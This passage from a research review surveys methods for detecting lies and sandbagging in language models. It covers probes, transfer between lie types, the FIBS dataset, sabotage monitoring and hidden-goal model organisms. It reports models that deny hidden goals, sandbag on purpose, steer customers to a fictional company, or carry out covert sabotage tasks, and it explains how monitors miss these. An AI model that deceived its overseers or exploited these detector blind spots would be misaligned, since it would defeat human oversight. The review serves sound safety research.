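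Starting from a real incident may help, because the original situation wasn't built as a test. An investigator can restore the conversation and files as they were just before the model acted, change one detail, and run the model again. This requires the developer to have saved both, and any outside services the model used may have changed since. A few dozen runs per condition are plenty to tell R1's 60.5% from 4.2%. But if the behaviour occurs in only 1% of reruns, it takes about 4,700 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has halved that rate.

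## Do detectors built for one kind of failure catch the other?

Some detectors trained on one kind of ordinary error also catch another. For example, Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on invented details, but the probes also separated right from wrong maths solutions fairly well. Lie detectors often fail to carry over even from one kind of lie to another, so it is hard to predict how they would handle honest mistakes.

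### From one kind of lie to another

One possible reason for this failure is that detectors usually learn from lies that people or other models wrote. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this idea at Anthropic by collecting lies that models produced themselves. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing a family's spokesperson denied a criminal conviction that it confirmed when asked neutrally. In another, a chess model chose the worse of two moves after reading that a high rating would lead to its shutdown.

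A reply counted as a candidate lie if it contradicted the same model's answer when it was not under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the full record, and about 25% of the labels changed.

The team trained models from the Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?". They trained on half the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than asking an untrained model. Neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap.

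Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on one kind of denied ability worked well on the chess setting, where the model also claims less ability than it has. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies hardly caught sandbagging at all. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

1. The model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught models to pick whichever option had a star beside it. The models then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason, not hiding one.
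2. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure may agree with the user just because the wording of the question tipped the balance. In one of the settings about agreement, the review changed 46% of the labels.
3. The prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may, while in that role, believe the company's story about a product recall.

The last two explanations apply Smith and colleagues' objections to deception labels. In all three cases, some of the training examples labeled as lies would not be lies, and the detector could still score well by learning what each setting looks like. A made-up reason for following a star is closer to an honest mistake, so these detectors may have trained on an unintended mixture of the two failures. The study didn't test which explanation is right.

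Larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie, and models of all sizes did better when the question was about another AI than about themselves. However, some settings were easy for a reader of the whole transcript because the prompt openly told the model to lie.

### When the ranking reverses

Detectors can do worse than chance on datasets they weren't trained on. In an experiment on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each linear probe was trained on one of three datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On unseen examples from their own dataset, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91, where chance is 0.5. On the other two datasets the average was 0.47, and probes trained on role-play scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging.

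An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cases backwards. At 0.16, a random deceptive response outscores a random honest one only 16% of the time. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would find fewer deceptive responses than one who picked at random.

Reversing every score would turn 0.16 into 0.84, so the probe has found a real difference between the two groups. But knowing to reverse the scores requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, and enough of those could be used to train a new probe. The difference may have little to do with deception, since the role-play responses were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging ones were multiple-choice answers. The small models were also reading text that Llama 3.3 70B had written, so the experiment gives little evidence about how probes handle a model's own lies.

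A single average can hide a detector's failure on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test, 2,806 followed an instruction to deceive and only 122 were spontaneous. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 2% of the spontaneous lies, which the paper attributes to their subtlety. A detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still have an overall recall of 96%.

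### One probe or many?

If different lies leave different traces, it might be better to train a separate probe for each. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, kept Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method of contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, but wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery. They also tried many general wordings. The average results on ten datasets, using the model Gemma 2 9B, were:

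| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original general instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 16 probes for each dataset, and the best probe's score is partly luck. They therefore split each dataset in two and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is probably real.

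That method needs labelled examples of the lies the probe is meant to catch. In a second test, the researchers chose the probe using only the name of the deception type. The matched probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the original general probe for 12. A specialised probe can therefore help someone who knows what kind of deception to expect, but an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal may not know which probe to use.

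Comparing the probes themselves can also predict transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures how similar the directions used by different probes are, adjusting for how the activations vary. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. However, the method again requires a probe for each kind of falsehood, and therefore labelled examples of both.

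### Much better results from FIBS

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports far better transfer. Its dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each transcript is labelled for whether the final reply contains a knowing falsehood, a narrower target than deception.

The researchers distinguish falsehoods by the evidence needed to label them. A *contextual* falsehood contradicts either something in the transcript, such as the result of a search the model has just run, or a fact that any competent model knows. An *introspective* falsehood can only be labelled with further knowledge about the model, such as whether its training gave it a hidden goal. The researchers trained the probes on contextual falsehoods, which are much easier to collect, then tested them on both kinds.

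Most of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?":

| Earlier answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

A probe can only get these right by relating the "yes" to whether the earlier answer was false, because neither is enough on its own.

Two of the four probe designs read only the last token of the reply. One uses linear probes at several layers, and the other uses small neural networks. The remaining two designs read all the tokens of the final exchange. The "EFC" probe uses averages of the activations and the way they vary together, and the "axial" probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.

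At test time the researchers often added a question and filled in each possible reply in turn:

contrast score = score after the false reply − score after the honest reply

For "Did you respond truthfully?", a liar's false reply is "yes". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

In the sabotage tests, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task as well. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena task set and 0.980 on BashArena. The best text monitors given only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, respectively.

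The gap was larger when the thresholds were strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless steps. At that level, the best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. However, the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed probe might do worse.

The probes also had an advantage over the text monitors because they read the activations of a model that had received the side task, while the text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Still, detecting that a side task existed would not have been enough, because harmless steps before the sabotage began also counted as failure-free cases.

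For hidden goals, the team used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it did not have. AUROCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the models and were 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assume a user's gender. Like Cooney and colleagues, the team kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, but the probes did not have access to that reasoning.

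### The denials that FIBS missed

The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at maths when the questions are in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. As evidence, they cite their finding that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript contained an example of the underperformance.

That fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. With the example in the transcript, the denial becomes a contextual falsehood, which is what the probe was trained on, so the probe might have improved even if the model had known about its goal all along. A separate method of reading the model's activations also supported their explanation. Without such independent evidence, this kind of explanation is risky, because one could excuse any miss by saying that the model must not have believed it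 was lying.

For the eighth model organism, the probe's performance depended on the type of user described in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they ask about renting computer chips. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. It denies the goal to both groups. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free-tier user. The free-tier result is no better than chance at that threshold, although the AUROC was 0.75.

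The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classifies the denial as not a lie. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal, because the model would still promote Bird Labs to businesses.

### Why did FIBS succeed where others failed?

The studies differ in their data, their detectors and what they count as a failure, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Detectors probably don't need to train on a model's own lies. Hopkins and colleagues used such lies and got poor transfer, while nearly all the FIBS transcripts came from models other than the ones being tested.

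A detector's capacity doesn't seem to explain much either. On the larger models, the four FIBS designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on SHADE-Arena, except on Kimi K3, where the two that read many tokens scored 0.98 and the linear one scored 0.89. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also found only occasional gains from more complex probes. On four kinds of lie by a Mistral model, a simple linear probe averaged 0.47 and one that allowed for interactions between activations averaged 0.42. A probe trained on labelled examples from each test set averaged 0.93, so the activations contained the information, but the general probes had not learned to use it. Hopkins and colleagues used entire language models as detectors, which have far more capacity than a linear probe, and these also failed on new lies.

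Performance on SHADE-Arena improved with more training data and was still rising at the full FIBS training set of about 153,000 transcripts. Every smaller sample contained equal numbers of transcripts from the same 28 sources, so this experiment varied the amount of data but not its breadth.

A large training set is not enough to make a probe reliable. The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues included eight earlier probes, one of them trained on 129,776 replies. That probe scored 0.03 on the test where the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. Their own probe scored 1.00 after training on simpler data that no longer linked truth with following instructions. The FIBS questions with all four combinations of answer and reply probably help for a similar reason, by removing an easy shortcut.

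Removing one shortcut can still leave others. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three: how likely the model was to produce the answer, whether the answer agreed with a character's private belief, and whether it followed instructions. On the model Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three tests almost perfectly. But it scored 0.17 when true and false replies followed the same character prompt, so it must rely on some other shortcut.

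The most important difference may be the target. A second model's review of the FIBS labels suggested that fewer than 1% were wrong, compared with the 25% that changed in the Anthropic study. It is easier to label a reply that contradicts a search result than to decide whether a flattering answer is a lie. But the FIBS probes' narrower target excludes deception that involves no false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive this way, and that truth probes miss it.

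The follow-up question also accounts for some of the performance. On the hidden-goal models, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a method with no trained probe. They asked the model whether its last answer was truthful and compared its probabilities of replying "no" and "yes". The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe, so neither the large dataset nor the complex probe was necessary for ranking lies above honest denials on these models. The trained probes did better than this method on agent sabotage.

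This also reduces the contrast with Cooney and colleagues' weak results. Part of the gap probably comes from their use of balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold. A fairer comparison would be to train the FIBS probes on the Anthropic data and the Anthropic detectors on FIBS, using the same models and measures.

### What should each detector flag?

Even a lie detector that transferred perfectly from one kind of lie to every other might not catch mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a linesman who wrongly tells a football referee that a player is offside. The referee believes the linesman, so repeating the call is honest even though the call is false.

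With a perfect detector of each kind, the verdicts would be:

| Answer | Error detector | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model believes it | Silent | Silent |
| False, but the model believes it | Flag | Silent |
| False, and the model knows it | Flag | Flag |
| True, but the model thinks it is false | Silent | Flag |

The referee's call belongs in the second row. The last row covers a model that tries to lie but has its facts wrong and says something true by accident.

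A perfect error detector would catch nearly all lies, but a perfect lie detector would flag no honest mistakes. If a lie detector doesn't flag honest mistakes, that suggests it responds to what the model believes and not just to whether the answer is wrong. But a broken detector wouldn't flag them either, so the detector also has to catch lies about similar questions at the same threshold.

Real error detectors are less likely to cross over than the table suggests, since one that looks for uncertainty can miss a confident liar.

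Invented facts are a difficult case for lie detectors. A model that makes up a date may have no belief about the correct one, or it may represent its answer as made up. In the second case it is knowingly stating a falsehood, so a lie detector that flags it is correct.

### From what a model knows to whether it lies

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of whether error detectors also catch lies. It takes a signal of whether a model knows an answer and tests it on false claims of ignorance. The test data came from models that said they didn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although they had shown elsewhere that they did. A lie and an honest denial can therefore be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

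They built the detector without using any lies that a model had chosen to tell:

1. Collect 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as private details about real places that nobody recorded.
2. Write the same denials of knowledge as the model's reply to every question, and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones.

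The result is a direction, v, in the space of activations. The score for a new reply is

score = h · v

where h is the average of the reply's activations. A higher score means that the model's state looks more as it does when it knows the answer.

In error detection, this signal would normally be reassuring, but when the reply is "I do not know", it is evidence of a lie. Anyone using it to detect lies therefore has to take account of what the reply says.

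The main results, with the wording of the replies held fixed or nearly so, were:

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The right-hand column shows the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. This level is well above 0.5 partly because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a direction can separate them by topic. The knowledge direction exceeded it clearly on two models, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The difference in topics also means we can't attribute the whole result to knowledge.

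Fixing the wording was essential. The team also built a detector by having the model play characters who either admit or deny what they know. On Llama, it flagged 88% of the false denials but also 95% of the honest ones, so it had mostly learned to recognise denials.

The knowledge direction is still far from a usable lie detector. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each of five Llama datasets, it caught 21% of the lies on average. When Gemma was following instructions to deceive, the direction tended to rate honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies (AUROC 0.28). The experiments show that information about what a model knows can help detect one kind of lie, false claims of ignorance, but they don't test whether an existing error detector, such as Obeso and colleagues' probe, can detect lies.

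### From lies to honest mistakes

No published study appears to set a deception probe's threshold in advance and then report how often the probe flags a model's own honest mistakes, though several come close.

The most direct test is an early one by Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*. Levy trained a probe on honest and dishonest instructions to Mistral-7B, then tried it on unanswerable questions, which are likely to make a model invent an answer. The probe reacted to invented answers as well as to lies. But it also reacted to fiction and to correct answers on reasoning and coding tasks, so its reaction to invented answers is weak evidence that it recognises falsehoods. Gupta and colleagues' tests with a model playing a medieval peasant don't settle the question either, because the model knows the right answer.

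Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. One model learned to give correct answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger word. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how complex each model's activations were:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σs measure the strength of the separate patterns in the activations, strongest first, so the residual rank is the share left after the top eight. For the small model GPT-2, the residual rank was 0.165 when the first model gave wrong answers and 0.077 for the naive liar, although both gave the same answers.

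Nyoma concludes that the measure tracks a conflict with the model's knowledge. But the first model also scored only 0.076 when it answered correctly without the trigger word, and the naive liar's prompts had no trigger word. The trigger word could therefore have caused the difference.

Nyoma also compared instructed lies with answers that models made up without being told to lie. On Phi-3-mini, the measure separated the two perfectly in a test with 34 lies. On the smallest Qwen model, made-up answers also had raised scores, which suggests that the measure partly reflects uncertainty there. The lies followed long role-play instructions, and longer prompts tend to raise the score, so prompt length may explain some of the separation. A check with prompts of equal length still separated lies from honest answers, but it didn't include made-up answers.

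There is also some evidence that lies and mistakes involve different processes. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions it nearly always answered correctly unless told to lie. Switching off 12 selected attention heads, out of 1,024, reduced instructed lying to roughly the rate of ordinary errors. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. However, the model's lies also depended on its attention to words such as "lie" in the prompt, so some of the 12 heads may simply carry the instruction. In that case, with those heads switched off, the model would answer as if it had not been told to lie.

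Natarajan and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. Besides their deception probes, they trained seven control probes, including one for hallucination and one for ignorance. The control probes' scores formed a separate group from the deception probes' scores. This suggests that instructing a model to invent things affects its activations differently from instructing it to deceive, but it provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes without being instructed to.

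Detectors that read text can easily confuse the two failures. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a language model looking for sandbagging tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.66), which is understandable because a wrong answer may be the only visible sign of sandbagging. They also tested detectors trained on a numerical summary of the text, which caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but 2% when they came from the same model. The rate fell because the detectors had learned to recognise which model was writing.

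*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs a language-model judge not to count ordinary errors, such as a miscalculation or a misread option, as deception unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. But a deliberate wrong answer may leave no such evidence in the text for the judge to find.

How a detector treats mistakes matters because mistakes can be far more common than lies. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 1,000 honest mistakes and 10 lies, and a probe catches 9 of the lies and flags 1% of the correct answers:

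| Share of honest mistakes flagged | Mistakes flagged | Correct answers flagged | Lies caught | Precision for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90 | 9 | 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 90 | 9 | 3% |

A developer who measured false alarms only on correct answers would expect the first row and might get the second.

The missing test would not be hard to run. Hollinsworth and colleagues already have a set of multiple-choice questions to which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. By their description, they selected questions for the consistency of the model's answers, not their correctness, so the set may include settled misconceptions. Scoring these separately would show whether the probe flags the model when it sincerely gives its usual wrong answer. Where the hint pushed the model from a misconception to the right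 answer, the probe should flag that right answer. If the probe flagged none of 300 sincere mistakes, its false positive rate on them would be at most about 1%.

A probe that passed this test would still miss some dangerous models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that lies about its behaviour with a "fanatic" that sincerely believes its harmful answers are right. The probes detected the liar 96% to 100% of the time but missed the fanatic. They were correct as lie detectors, because the fanatic was not lying. To catch the fanatic, a developer would have to check what the model does, whatever it believes.
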